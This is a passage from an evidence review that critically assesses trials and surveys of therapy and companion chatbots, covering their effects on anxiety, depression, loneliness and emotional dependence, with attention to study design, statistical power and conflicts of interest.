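Trauma symptoms improved slightly in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, quotes Shoshani as saying that trauma may need specialised treatment and human care. That may be true, but the trial was a poor test of whether Kai can treat trauma, because the students' trauma scores averaged only about 4 out of 16, close to the norm for young adults.

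Dolan reports that students who used Kai also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. The team had predicted this in the trial's ISRCTN registration, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025). The change is good if these students no longer needed therapy, but not if they still needed it and settled for a chatbot. A service that offers a chatbot to people on a waiting list should check the symptoms of anyone who then gives up their place.

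Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the product, and a professor at Reichman University, where the trial took place. The trial is registered as self-funded. A research assistant with no link to the company randomised the participants, and the data analysts did not know which group was which. These safeguards are useful, but the students' hopes could still have influenced their answers.

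The registration raises two other concerns. The team registered the trial on 12 May 2025, about a month after it began collecting data. The team also listed substance use as a primary outcome, but the main paper's abstract does not mention it, and the 977-student paper gives no results for it. The registration also describes a second experiment, which would compare Kai with individual counselling at the university. That would be a much better test of whether Kai can match a therapist, but no results were listed as of the last update in April 2026.

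### Whether lonely students benefited more

The 977-student paper was mainly about who benefits. Shoshani's team had predicted in the registration that Kai would help students more if they were lonely, had little social support or felt insecure in close relationships. The results, compared with the waitlist, fit the prediction.

| Students' starting point | Kai's effect on anxiety (GAD-7 points) |
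|---|---|
| High loneliness | −2.9 |
| Low loneliness | −1.1 |
| Low social support | −2.7 |
| High social support | −2.1 |
| High anxious attachment (fear of rejection) | −2.6 |
| Low anxious attachment | −1.6 |
| High avoidant attachment (discomfort with closeness) | −2.4 |
| Low avoidant attachment | −2.0 |

Loneliness made the largest difference, and it was the only one of the four factors that also predicted a larger benefit for depression (2.1 points against 1.2). Murayama and Takase's Tokyo robot also seemed to help people with few social contacts more, but their analysis had no comparison group. The Kai result is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing lonely students who had Kai with lonely students who did not.

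Lonely students may have appeared to benefit most from the chatbot partly because those on the waitlist did especially badly. The group therapy results fit this explanation, since group therapy had no effect on anxiety on average but also appeared to help lonelier students more. If loneliness worsens anxiety in people who get no help, almost any regular support might show the same pattern.

Shoshani and colleagues attribute the result to how much students used Kai. The loneliest students wrote about 2,490 words a week and the least lonely about 1,217, and students who sent more messages improved more. But the students chose how much to write. Those who found Kai helpful had a reason to keep writing, so heavy use may be a result of feeling better as well as a cause. The team did not plan this analysis in detail in advance and advises caution. To find out whether more use helps, researchers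 would have to assign some people to use the chatbot more often than others.

The paper reports the students' loneliness only at the start of the trial, so it does not show whether Kai made anyone less lonely. A university could reasonably offer Kai to anxious students who are also lonely, but this trial provides no evidence for promoting it as a treatment for loneliness.

### A specialised chatbot against ChatGPT

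Many people already have a general-purpose chatbot on their phone, so a service paying for a specialised one needs to know what it adds. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a study of 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, 44 people used ChatMind, the specialised chatbot, 60 used ChatGPT and 43 only filled in questionnaires. The ChatGPT group had no therapy programme to follow and were told to talk to it three times a week, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them.

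ChatMind and ChatGPT both reduced depression on the PHQ-9 compared with no treatment, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations respectively. The difference between them was 0.2 points on the 27-point scale. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression questionnaire, which also measures how much depression interferes with daily life.

These results give a buyer no reason to pay more for ChatMind, but they don't prove that the two are equally good. With groups of 44 and 60 people, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.55 standard deviations, which is larger than either chatbot's effect compared with no treatment. Of ChatMind's users, 39 per cent completed all nine sessions, compared with 62 per cent of ChatGPT's. The main analysis counted everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they finished,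 so it could understate how well a therapy works for people who complete it. For a service, though, the average effect across everyone offered the product is usually more useful.

The benefit over no treatment is also uncertain. Only one of the two depression questionnaires showed it, and participants knew which group they were in. The only reward for taking part was access to ChatMind, so people in the questionnaire group may have been disappointed not to get it straight away. The team recruited partly through a wellbeing app owned by ChatMind's parent company, whose users may be unusually keen on such products.

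This is almost certainly the pilot trial that Birk and colleagues describe, so it should not count as a second piece of evidence that general chatbots do as well as specialised ones. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in the winter of 2024 to 2025, when the trial took place. Newer versions of ChatGPT or ChatMind might do better or worse in a similar trial. A service could repeat the comparison with current versions fairly cheaply, but it would need to recruit several hundred people.

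### Larger effects in people who are more unwell

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of chatbots*, Sohn and colleagues (2026) pooled 39 trials, many more than any of the reviews of robots. The average effect was 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety, which Birk and colleagues use as benchmarks.

That average combines an effect of 0.64 in clinical samples with one of 0.07 in nonclinical samples. On a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5, those would be 3.2 points and about a third of a point. Therabot's advantage of 3.5 points over its waitlist is close to the clinical figure, which suggests that it did about as well as other chatbots tested on people with similar problems.

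The difference makes sense, since people with few symptoms have little to gain. But the trials may also have differed in other ways, such as the chatbots they tested or what the comparison group received, so severity may not explain all of it. A single trial that recruits people with symptoms of varying severity is a better test. The Kai trial offers some support for the role of severity, because so many of its more anxious users fell below the cut-off.

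An employer that gives a chatbot to its whole staff should therefore expect very little change in average depression or anxiety. A clinic with a waiting list has more reason to try one. However, Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials at high risk of bias, so the clinic should expect an effect smaller than 0.64. The Kai trial also excluded students who were suicidal or psychotic, and some people on the clinic's waiting list may be both depressed and at risk.

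### Weak and strong comparisons

The evidence that chatbots work comes mostly from comparisons with waitlists, reading material or no treatment. Shao and colleagues searched for trials in students up to August 2026 and pooled these weak comparisons separately from trials that compared one chatbot with another. The table also includes results from Kuta and colleagues. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms with the first product named.

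| Comparison | Trials | Depression (95% confidence interval) | Anxiety (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots against weak controls, students | 3 for depression, 4 for anxiety | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.27) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.27) |
| ChatMind against no treatment | 1 | −0.47 | −0.37, not significant |
| ChatGPT against no treatment | 1 | −0.44 | −0.27, not significant |
| MYLO against ELIZA, students | 2 | 0.17 (−0.58 to 0.91) | 0.19 (−0.56 to 0.94) |
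| ChatMind against ChatGPT | 1 | Close to zero, not significant | −0.11, not significant |

The first row depends heavily on the trial of Kai, which was far larger than most in this field. Kai's effect against its waitlist, calculated from the 12-week scores, is about −0.40 for depression and −0.48 for anxiety. Four of the ten main trials in the review, including the 2017 Woebot trial, are not in these averages because their results were not reported in a form that Shao and colleagues could pool.

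MYLO is a scripted chatbot that asks questions to help people think through a problem. The two trials compared it with ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions. If MYLO's method relieved distress better than simply typing about a problem, distress should have fallen more with MYLO than with ELIZA. The trials found no sign of this, but the confidence intervals are so wide that MYLO could be much better or much worse than ELIZA. Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, and the certainty of the evidence from comparisons with weak controls as low.

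Together with the ChatMind trial, these results raise the possibility that much of the benefit comes from things any chatbot provides, such as a regular time to put worries into words. People's expectations could also explain some of it. Chatbots could still be useful in either case, but there would be less reason to pay for one with a special method.

Few trials compare chatbots with human treatment. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a scoping review, describes one in which four weeks of Woebot reduced depression about as much as a clinician-led cognitive behavioural therapy group. The review calls Woebot "noninferior", meaning not unacceptably worse, but this claim is hard to assess because the review gives no effect size and notes that the trial reported no significance testing.

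### Scripted and generative chatbots

Generative chatbots hold more natural conversations than scripted ones, but they have not clearly relieved symptoms better. Against weak controls, the effect on depression was 0.47 for the generative ChatMind, about 0.40 for the partly scripted Kai, and 0.44 for the scripted Woebot of 2017. Woebot's comparison group was given an e-book to read, while the other two comparison groups got nothing. Therabot's results look better, but its participants were much more unwell, and chatbots of all kinds seem to help such people more.

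Comparing results across trials can't show which type of chatbot works better, because trials of newer chatbots also tend to differ in therapy, country and comparison group. Shao and colleagues therefore made no claims about this. The narrative review of 14 studies of cognitive behavioural chatbots found that depression fell consistently in the short term but that results for anxiety were mixed, so a chatbot that helps with one may not help with the other.

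Woebot's makers could run a much cleaner test, since they could change how the chatbot produced its replies and leave the rest of the programme alone. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes such a trial from 2023, in which 81 people used a version of Woebot with generative elements and 79 used the scripted version. Neither the participants nor the researchers were supposed to know who had which version, so hopes about AI should have affected both groups equally. But the trial lasted only two weeks and focused on safety and user experience. With 160 people, it could reliably detect a difference in symptoms only if the difference was at least about 0.44 standard deviations, as large as Woebot's whole advantage over an e-book.

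## Whether companion chatbots reduce loneliness

Therapy chatbots target symptoms, but many people use chatbots for company, which is what apps such as Replika sell. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly a fifth of Replika's App Store reviews mention loneliness, and that those reviews average 4.7 stars out of 5. Only people who feel strongly enough write reviews, so these ratings can't show how the app affects an average user. Randomised experiments are better suited to measuring that, though their results depend heavily on when researchers ask about loneliness. People usually feel less lonely just after a chat, but most trials lasting two weeks or more have found no benefit, and in the largest of them loneliness rose.

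### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas's team recruited 601 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave each of them one of five activities to do for 15 minutes. Some chatted with Jessie, a GPT-3 chatbot instructed to be a talkative companion. Others exchanged text messages with another participant, who was a stranger. Before and after the activity, people answered three questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale about how they felt at that moment, scored here out of 100.

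| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −0.25 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −0.30 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 0.15 |

The chatbot clearly did almost 12 points better than doing nothing. But the people who did nothing had to sit without a phone, a television or a pet, which is not how most people who are alone at home spend an evening. They became lonelier, and that increase accounts for nearly 5 of the 12 points.

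The comparison with YouTube is closer to real life, and the result is less clear. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did better because loneliness fell significantly after chatting but not after watching videos. However, loneliness fell only 3.7 points more with the chatbot. A rough calculation from the published test statistics gives a confidence interval for this difference of about −1 to 8, so YouTube may have been just as good.

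The same applies to the finding that the chatbot worked as well as a person. Loneliness fell by almost the same amount in both groups, but with only about 50 people in each, the true effect of either could have been 6 points better than the other. The person was also a stranger doing a paid task, which is a low standard for human company.

The table covers only 227 of the 601 people recruited. The team excluded about half of the recruits for failing comprehension checks, mostly because they misread one confusing question, and also excluded everyone who realized the disguised chatbot was a chatbot. The results were similar when the team included people who had failed that question. People who couldn't find a human partner within a minute also went to the disguised chatbot, so assignment was not fully random.

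### Feeling heard

A second experiment tested why the chatbot helped. It used three chatbots that all ran on GPT-4, and their instructions were almost the only difference between them. The 1,381 participants chatted for 15 minutes with a caring companion, an assistant that helped without showing emotion, or a limited assistant that handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and by 2.1 with the unemotional assistant, and rose by 0.5 with the limited one.

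The paper reports that the companion outperformed the limited assistant by 0.50 standard deviations and the ordinary one by 0.38. These figures are based on the standard deviation of people's changes in score, a method that also makes the Tokyo robot's effect look twice as large. Using the standard deviation of the scores themselves, about 29 points, gives roughly 0.32 and 0.23.

Participants also rated how far they felt heard, meaning that the chatbot seemed to understand them and respond with care. The averages were 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the ordinary assistant and 12 for the limited one. The team then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Of the companion's advantage over the ordinary assistant, it attributed about 6.1 points to feeling heard and 1.2 to how competently the chatbot held a conversation. (The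 working paper appears to have swapped two of its competence figures, and 1.2 is the one that fits the ratings.)

Because the team randomised the instructions, the experiment is good evidence that a caring manner matters. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason, because participants rated their loneliness and how heard they felt within minutes of each other, and someone whose mood had lifted might also have rated the chatbot more highly.

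A final experiment with 713 people asked about loneliness only after the chat, so an earlier answer could not influence the later one. The average loneliness score was 25.6 with the companion and 36.9 with the limited assistant, an effect of −0.40. This is the cleanest result in the series. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that neither distraction nor talking about oneself fully explains the benefit.

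### A week of daily chats

In the week-long study, Jessie ran on a newer model and had a memory of earlier conversations. About 400 people were to chat with it for 15 minutes a day, and a similar number only rated their loneliness once a day. The main analysis covers the 314 people in the chat group and 362 in the comparison group who completed all seven days. Including the dropouts gave similar results.

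Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, an effect of −0.20. It fell most on the first day, and by a smaller, roughly constant amount on later days. After chatting, users scored about 5.5 points lower on loneliness than the comparison group.

The relief from each chat also seems to have gone by the next day. Chatbot users' loneliness scores fell by about 6 points during a chat, to an average of 30.7. The comparison group scored about 5.5 points higher than that, or about 36, which is almost exactly where the chatbot users stood before each chat.

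Loneliness scores fell during the week-long study, but they also fell by about 1.4 points a day among people who had no chatbot, so the decline is not evidence of a lasting benefit from the chatbot. De Freitas (2026), who led the study, agrees in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describing the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief". A seller who cites the study as proof that users become less lonely is claiming more than De Freitas does.

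### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. Every day for two weeks, students in one group each texted a randomly chosen fellow student, those in another chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and those in the third wrote one sentence about their day (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). The researchers measured loneliness once before the trial and once after it.

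The loneliness changes in the table come from 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The last column shows how many students continued during an optional third week, and comes from Hepburn's interview with Li in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better*.

| Daily activity | Change in loneliness | Carried on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Texting a fellow student | About −9% | 33% |
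| Chatting with Sam | About −2% | 14% |
| Writing one sentence | About −2% | 3% |

Students who texted each other ended up significantly less lonely than those who kept the journal, but students who chatted with Sam did not. Sam and the journal produced the same change, so texting a fellow student had an advantage of roughly 7 percentage points over both. On a 20-item UCLA scale with a starting score of 40, that would be just under 3 points.

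Sam's one benefit was that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing in the journal. Li compares the chatbot to a painkiller that temporarily eases a symptom, which fits the week-long study.

The trial also complicates the idea that people become less lonely because they feel heard. Li's team used a language model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations for empathy, and Sam's messages scored well above those of the human partners. Students wrote less sympathetically to Sam than to each other, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party, and about a third of the student pairs exchanged contact details. The trial can't separate these explanations, but a university could start pairing students up without knowing which is right.

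De Freitas raises two objections to the result. First, the human pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, which *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) confirms. That meeting may have given them an advantage over Sam, but it doesn't explain why Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal. Second, Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Li told Hepburn that the team built in a memory so that students could pick up where they had left off, which seems to answer this objection.

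The sample is a more serious limit for anyone serving isolated people, because most of the students were not very lonely to begin with and lived among thousands of potential friends. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well behind the best ones. A better model might hold students' interest for longer, but Sam was already more empathetic than their human partners, so it isn't clear that more empathy would help.

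### Three weeks of Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and both groups averaged 6.6 days a week. The word games were a sensible comparison because they also gave people something new to do on a screen each day, but without conversation.

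Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness on the 20-item UCLA scale or in social health, a broader measure of how content people are with their friendships, family and community. A trial of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The result therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the Tokyo robot's 0.28.

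The groups did differ in how strongly they said they wanted support, company or someone to talk to. After one and two weeks, Replika users scored about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.5 for the word-game players, but by day 21 the groups no longer differed. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with others. Such a desire might lead someone to phone a friend, but the result could equally mean that talking to Replika left people more aware of what they were missing.

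The paper puts more weight on a second finding. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, for instance as having feelings or being conscious. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported that Replika had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better. In the mediation analysis, seeing Replika as humanlike accounted for about 57 per cent of the link between wanting company and reporting an effect on social life.

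This result is much weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups, because participants were randomly assigned to use Replika but not to see it as humanlike. Those who saw it that way may have been more sociable, imaginative or enthusiastic about AI, and any of these traits could also make them say that the chatbot had helped. The outcome was their own opinion of the chatbot's influence. On the social health scale, which didn't mention the chatbot, people who saw it as humanlike changed no more than anyone else.

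The word-game group gives another reason for doubt. Players who attributed humanlike qualities to the games also reported a larger effect on their social lives, and the link was about as strong as for Replika (0.31 against 0.30). Word games are unlikely to improve family relationships by seeming conscious, so some people probably just give higher ratings on every question. A better test would randomly assign people to a more or a less humanlike version of the same chatbot and then measure their loneliness.

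Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether more vulnerable people reacted differently. They identified 31 Replika users who were lonelier and had more mental health problems and lower self-esteem than the rest. These users reported no greater effect on their social lives, good or bad, than the others did, but a group of 31 is too small to be conclusive.

### Larger trials with ordinary users

Two trials published since mid-2026 are much larger, and neither supports chatbots as a remedy for loneliness. Both involved general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps.

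*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a trial in France in which half of the participants were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The trial included 12,365 adults, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those assigned to chat found the conversations pleasant, but compared with the other group, they became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

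Participants' hopes would normally have biased the results in the chatbots' favour, which makes a result against the chatbots more convincing. The outcomes also included dinners eaten alone, a measure that a passing mood is less likely to distort than a loneliness score.

The harm may be too small for any individual to notice, because a trial with about 6,000 people in each group can detect an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations. The trial also can't show that the AI caused the harm. Fréget suggests that the conversations may have prolonged rumination, but writing about personal problems in a diary for a month might have done the same. Li's journal group would not have shown this, because writing one sentence a day leaves little room for rumination.

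The French participants were also following instructions, whereas Replika users choose to seek company. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which draws on a four-week trial of ChatGPT, argues that this difference matters. If so, the French result applies more to a health service that urges everyone to confide in a chatbot than to one that offers a chatbot to those who ask.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. Among the 442 people who answered another survey two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

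The participants mostly used ChatGPT for work and information, so the trial does not test companionship. It does suggest that any chatbot might make people lonelier by replacing some of their contact with others. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. The effect is small, though, and people who volunteer to give up AI may expect to feel better.

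By contrast, in a longer study described by PsyPost, people who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than a group with access to counselling and mental health activities. No other result here covers such a long period, so the study is worth repeating properly. Before relying on it, a buyer should check how the researchers decided who got Replika and whether the Replika group had the same counselling.

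### Why the short and long results differ

De Freitas's experiments and Li's trial measured different things, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. De Freitas asked people how lonely they felt at that moment, straight after 15 minutes of friendly attention. Li asked students who had been chatting for two weeks how lonely they were in general. A person can feel better after a chat every evening and still have nobody to eat with. The week-long study found both results, since loneliness fell after every chat but there was no sign of an advantage by the next one.

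The comparison groups matter too. The chatbot looked best against sitting in silence and against a program that would discuss only grammar and sums. It looked no better than a one-sentence journal or Wordle when the trial lasted weeks. Most of the short experiments used weak comparisons and the longer ones used other daily activities, so the effects of trial length and comparison group are hard to separate. A short experiment against Wordle would help. De Freitas reports that his chatbot relieved momentary loneliness more than journaling did, which suggests that the timing of the loneliness question matters more than the comparison group.

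Momentary relief can be worth having, for example to a widow who can't sleep and doesn't want to wake her daughter. But a council or care service that buys a chatbot to reduce loneliness wants people to be less lonely even on days they don't use it. The buyer should ask the seller how long after their last chat users filled in the loneliness questionnaire, because answers given five minutes later are evidence only of momentary relief.

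### Whether a chatbot need only be better than nobody

Supporters can reply that this is the wrong standard for isolated people, who may not have a fellow student to text or friends they might neglect for a chatbot. For them, a chatbot only has to be better than no company. De Freitas has argued that society should "keep an open mind on any tool that helps at all" because it is doing so badly on loneliness. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on Li's trial, also thinks that chatbots might be more useful to isolated people, such as some older adults, than to students.

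If chatbots do harm by taking time away from friends, they would do less harm to people without friends. The French and Canadian participants had ordinary social lives, so their results may not carry over to a housebound man of 85. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a summary of De Freitas's research, lonelier people got more relief from the chatbot. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot did nothing.

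Companion chatbots could also harm isolated people more than others if they replace human contact. Someone whose only contact is a neighbour's weekly visit loses half of it by skipping every other visit, while a student who misses one dinner hardly notices. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes observational research that links intense chatbot use to lower wellbeing among people with small social networks, though unhappy people may use chatbots more. None of the companion chatbot trials described here recruited people because they were isolated, so supporters and critics are both extrapolating when they apply the results to isolated people.

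The argument also depends on the alternative being no company at all, which is often true for a person alone at three in the morning but usually not for a service with a budget. Li's team reduced loneliness by introducing students to each other, which costs very little, and volunteers in Texas reduced it with phone calls. A service that could arrange regular calls but buys a chatbot instead should judge the chatbot against those calls. Where nobody will make the calls, the fair comparison is with whatever the person already does alone, such as listening to the radio. No trial has shown that a chatbot is better than that for isolated people over several weeks.

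A trial could settle this with existing methods. It would recruit people who are lonely and also have few contacts, with the two measured separately, and randomly assign them to a companion chatbot, a regular call from a volunteer, or a solitary activity of equal length, such as audiobooks, for at least three months. Researchers would ask about loneliness at fixed times, regardless of when the last chat or call took place, and count how many people each participant saw or phoned. The trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between any two groups, so it would have to recruit roughly 750 if a fifth dropped out. If the chatbot did better than the audiobooks and contacts did not fall, the "better than nobody" argument would be right. If the volunteers did better still, a service would know how much more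 volunteer calls reduce loneliness than the chatbot does.

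## How to detect dependence and other harms

A chatbot can cheer up most of its users and still harm some of them. One person may come to need it and feel distressed without it, which researchers call emotional dependence. Another may stop seeing friends, put off treatment or follow bad advice in a crisis. A trial that reports only average loneliness or depression will miss most of these harms. The best-known finding from the one large trial on dependence did not come from the part the researchers randomised.

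### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups that used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for four weeks. About a third of the participants typed, a third spoke to a version with a neutral voice, and a third spoke to a version with a more engaging voice. Within each third, the team assigned some people to talk about personal matters and some about impersonal ones, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked.

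Most people used the chatbot lightly. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, reports 31,857 conversations, a little over one per person per day.

The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, so the trial can compare voice with text and personal with impersonal conversation. The paper's first version, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots seemed to protect people somewhat from loneliness and dependence, though less so among heavy users. The October 2025 revision found no significant effect of any assigned condition on loneliness, dependence, problematic use or contact with other people. Anyone citing the trial should check which version they are reading, since summaries from spring 2025 can only reflect the first.

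With about 327 people in each third of the sample, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations between voice and text. An engaging voice is therefore unlikely to have a large effect when people use it for five minutes a day. The trial tells us little about the effect on someone who talks to the same voice for two hours every night.

The finding that drew attention was that people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent, had more trouble controlling their use, and socialised less. The companion paper reports similar signs of dependence and low socialising among the heaviest tenth of users, both in the trial and in data from ordinary ChatGPT users. As in the Kai trial, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and some participants may have chatted more because they were lonely.

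Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, though the result for heavy users doesn't favor the company.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

Heavy use may make people lonelier, for instance by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. Or lonely people may simply chat more. Both could also be true at once, so that a lonely man turns to a chatbot, sees fewer people and becomes lonelier still. (A divorce or a lost job could also cause both the loneliness and the chatting, which makes all of this harder to untangle.)

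A service needs to know which explanation is right. A daily limit might help if heavy use causes loneliness. If loneliness causes heavy use, a limit would take away a comfort without making the person less lonely, and the service would do better to treat heavy use as a sign that someone needs a phone call.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year to see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company. People who used chatbots more also felt more isolated four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. This pattern fits the view that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other.

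The finding that chatbot use predicted later loneliness is less certain, because it appeared only when Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. Dunn suggests that a chatbot is less likely to shift people's sense of connection because it is a more stable part of how they see themselves.

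Another possible explanation is measurement error. Suppose two women both answer "sometimes" when asked whether they feel isolated, but one is closer to "often" and therefore chats more. Four months later, she is more likely than the other to answer "often", even if nothing in her life has changed. In the data, it will look as if she became more isolated after chatting more. A broader questionnaire usually reduces this error, which would also explain why the link faded.

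Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys and that 26 to 30 per cent used chatbots socially. The results therefore depend on a few hundred people. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

### Whether chatbots displace human company

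If chatbots make people lonelier, the most obvious explanation is that users spend less time with other people. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

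The team did not ask participants in the first survey how much time they spent with other people, so the study can't show that this time fell. A woman who uses a chatbot because she has moved to a city where she knows nobody would give the same answers as one who sees her friends less because of her chatbot.

According to the abstract, the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing was "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction", but less time with people accounts for only about a quarter of an already small link. People whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on wellbeing through less time with people, and about 0.06 lower for other reasons. The 0.06 was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't show it is zero.

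Dropout is a bigger problem for anyone interested in dependence, because intensive users and happier users were both less likely to return for the second survey. Most of the dropout had an ordinary cause, since about 60 per cent of the original sample were no longer active on the site where the team had recruited them. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but they acknowledge that this doesn't account for unmeasured ones.

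The study also found that people who used chatbots intensively at the start were using them more for companionship a year later, and confiding in them more, even after the team adjusted for how much they did so at the start. A product that a service offers for reminders or entertainment may therefore become a companion, so the service should watch for dependence even if it never meant to offer company. However, 108 of the 439 people who returned had stopped using chatbots altogether, which suggests that many users can stop.

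Research from the same laboratory, described by Stanford HAI, covers people with small social networks, who are more like the people care services worry about. They were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, which supports the view that loneliness leads to use. The link between this use and low wellbeing was strongest among people who chatted intensively, confided a great deal and had little human support.

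The survey measured everything at one time, so it doesn't show that the chatbot made people unhappy. Isolated people in the worst distress may confide in it most because they have nobody else to tell. The study still gives services good reason to monitor clients who confide heavily in a chatbot.

### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

For their main analysis in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used what people wrote on Reddit, a discussion site, rather than questionnaires. They collected each person's writing from the year before and the year after their first post in a community for users of the companion chatbot Replika. They then matched 1,984 of these people with others who had posted about similar things at similar rates. The comparison groups were 5,849 people from communities about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, 5,657 from communities about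 voice assistants, and 6,770 who posted about films or cute animals.

Software trained on earlier Reddit posts estimated what share of each person's writing expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The team then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the Replika users' change, so that events affecting everyone on Reddit equally cancel out. For example, if the share expressing loneliness rose by 0.7 percentage points among Replika users and by 0.1 in the comparison group, the estimate would be 0.6 percentage points.

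| Replika users compared with people posting about | Loneliness | Depression | Suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and similar chatbots | +0.58 | +1.28 | +1.39 |
| Voice assistants | +0.58 | +1.83 | +0.95 |
| Films or animals | +0.44 | +1.67 | +0.61 |

All nine increases were statistically significant and appear to be in percentage points. The paper also compares the groups in relative terms and reports a 63 to 106 per cent increase in posts expressing loneliness. The relative figures are presumably so much larger because few posts expressed loneliness to begin with.

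The team appears to have counted all of people's posts, including those in the Replika communities, where loneliness is a natural subject. One post the paper paraphrases came from someone on a fixed income who had been losing friends and wanted to know whether Replika could help. The software would probably count that as a lonely post written after the person started using Replika, although the writer was already lonely and may not have started using it yet. Repeating the analysis without posts from the Replika communities would be a simple check on this.

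Matching compares people who wrote similarly over the previous year, but it can't account for a marriage that ended last week, which may be why someone downloaded Replika. The software also misclassified about one post in ten in tests, so a small change in what people write about could shift the results by half a point.

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to use Replika for three weeks, so such trials are possible with willing volunteers, although Yuan and colleagues argue that they would be neither practical nor ethical. Keeping volunteers in their assigned groups for a year would be much harder.

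### Which explanation fits best

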